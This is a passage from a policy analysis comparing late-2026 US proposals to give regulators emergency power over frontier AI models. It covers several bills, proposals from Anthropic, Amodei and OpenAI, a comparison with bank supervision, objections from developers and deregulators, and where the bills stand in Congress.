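The bill would do little about a dangerous model that nobody was using. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes danger from how a developer stores a model, yet the Secretary could restrict only development, release and internal use. The Secretary could forbid a developer to use a model until its security improved, but a bankrupt developer could comply by leaving the weights unused on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could still copy them.

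### Stronger bills in December

By early December 2026 there were two more bills and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. All three would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

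The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to bank supervision. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, much as examiners do at large banks, and would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards.

The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve or how many resources go into building them, much as the Fed limited Wells Fargo's growth. The regulator could require "meaningful human oversight" too, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule would cover work that may never lead to a product or a visible incident.

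Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to take effect, but the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. Because of this delay, the Commerce Secretary would have to decide whether to issue any early orders without evaluators inside the companies.

### What the developers want

Politico published a confidential draft proposal from Anthropic on October 16. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

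Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from the kind of retaliation that Judge Rita Lin found in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It would take time, although Congress could limit the delay with a deadline like Dodd-Frank's 24 hours. The harder problem might be proving that a catastrophe was imminent when the only evidence was a disputed test result. Officials could reasonably go to court before imposing a long suspension, but they should be able to act alone for the first few days.

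In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

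OpenAI published its own blueprint on June 2. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the blueprint would turn state laws such as California's into federal law and then stop states from making their own rules. It would also strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Copying California's law would not give federal officials the power to halt dangerous work.

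### How the proposals compare

The entries for the last four proposals come from published summaries. "Not mentioned" means that the summary describes no such power.

| Proposal | Stop a release | Stop internal training | Replace managers | Fund operations | Take custody of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank regulators' powers, for comparison | Can halt an unsafe product | Can halt an unsafe internal practice | Yes | Yes, after a takeover | Control all of a bank's assets after a takeover |
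| AI Kill Switch Act | Only after an incident | Possibly, after an incident | No | No | No, but the company must preserve them |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent | No | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Yes, and can limit the pace | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, by refusing approval | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
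| Anthropic's leaked draft | Only through a court | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Amodei's plan | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The bills would therefore give officials power to say no, but officials would still depend on the developer's managers to comply. That would usually be enough at a solvent company whose managers feared prison or large fines, but not if the managers lied about where the weights were or the people who could shut the model down had left. A bank regulator in that position could remove the managers or take over the bank.

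The two July bills also provide no money to keep hospitals and other customers supplied after an order. A rich developer could pay for this itself. But losing its best model might bankrupt a developer that was already short of cash, which would put its weights at risk. New Consensus's proposed technology receiver could take over such a company once it was failing.

### Objections from developers, safety groups and deregulators

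Developers' strongest objection is that officials could shut down a valuable product on weak evidence. Anthropic raised this objection to the June order. The Kill Switch Act would not fully solve the problem, because the department that issued an order would also decide the first appeal. The FRONTIER Act has the same flaw for its first few weeks. An independent technical panel could review the evidence within days while the order stayed in force.

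Supporters think a shutdown requirement could also help the industry. One quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. This is plausible for a hospital choosing a supplier, but less so for a model that its developer uses only internally. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also endorsed the bill, and MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, calls it a commonsense safeguard.

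Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI developers, praised the July bill's auditing rules and its narrower limits on state laws but still wanted changes.

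David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. This is a serious concern about licensing, because an established developer can handle months of paperwork more easily than a new one. It is a weaker argument against emergency orders, which would mostly apply to the companies with the most powerful models.

Other conservatives object to federal rules that override state laws. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, called overriding them a "non-starter" when Obernolte and Trahan released their earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, which answers Roy's objection but removes something OpenAI wanted in return for federal regulation.

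### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its energy and science committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). No AI bill that a committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Lieu had hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act this year.

The Senate has not moved faster. Talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). President Trump still opposed regulation that month, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His administration has since become more willing to intervene. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and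 colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach to releases into law.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, including Sanders's. Democrats will control the new Congress, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that they want to prioritize preventing AI's worst harms. To enact a bill, they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January, most of its rules would not take effect until the summer of 2028.
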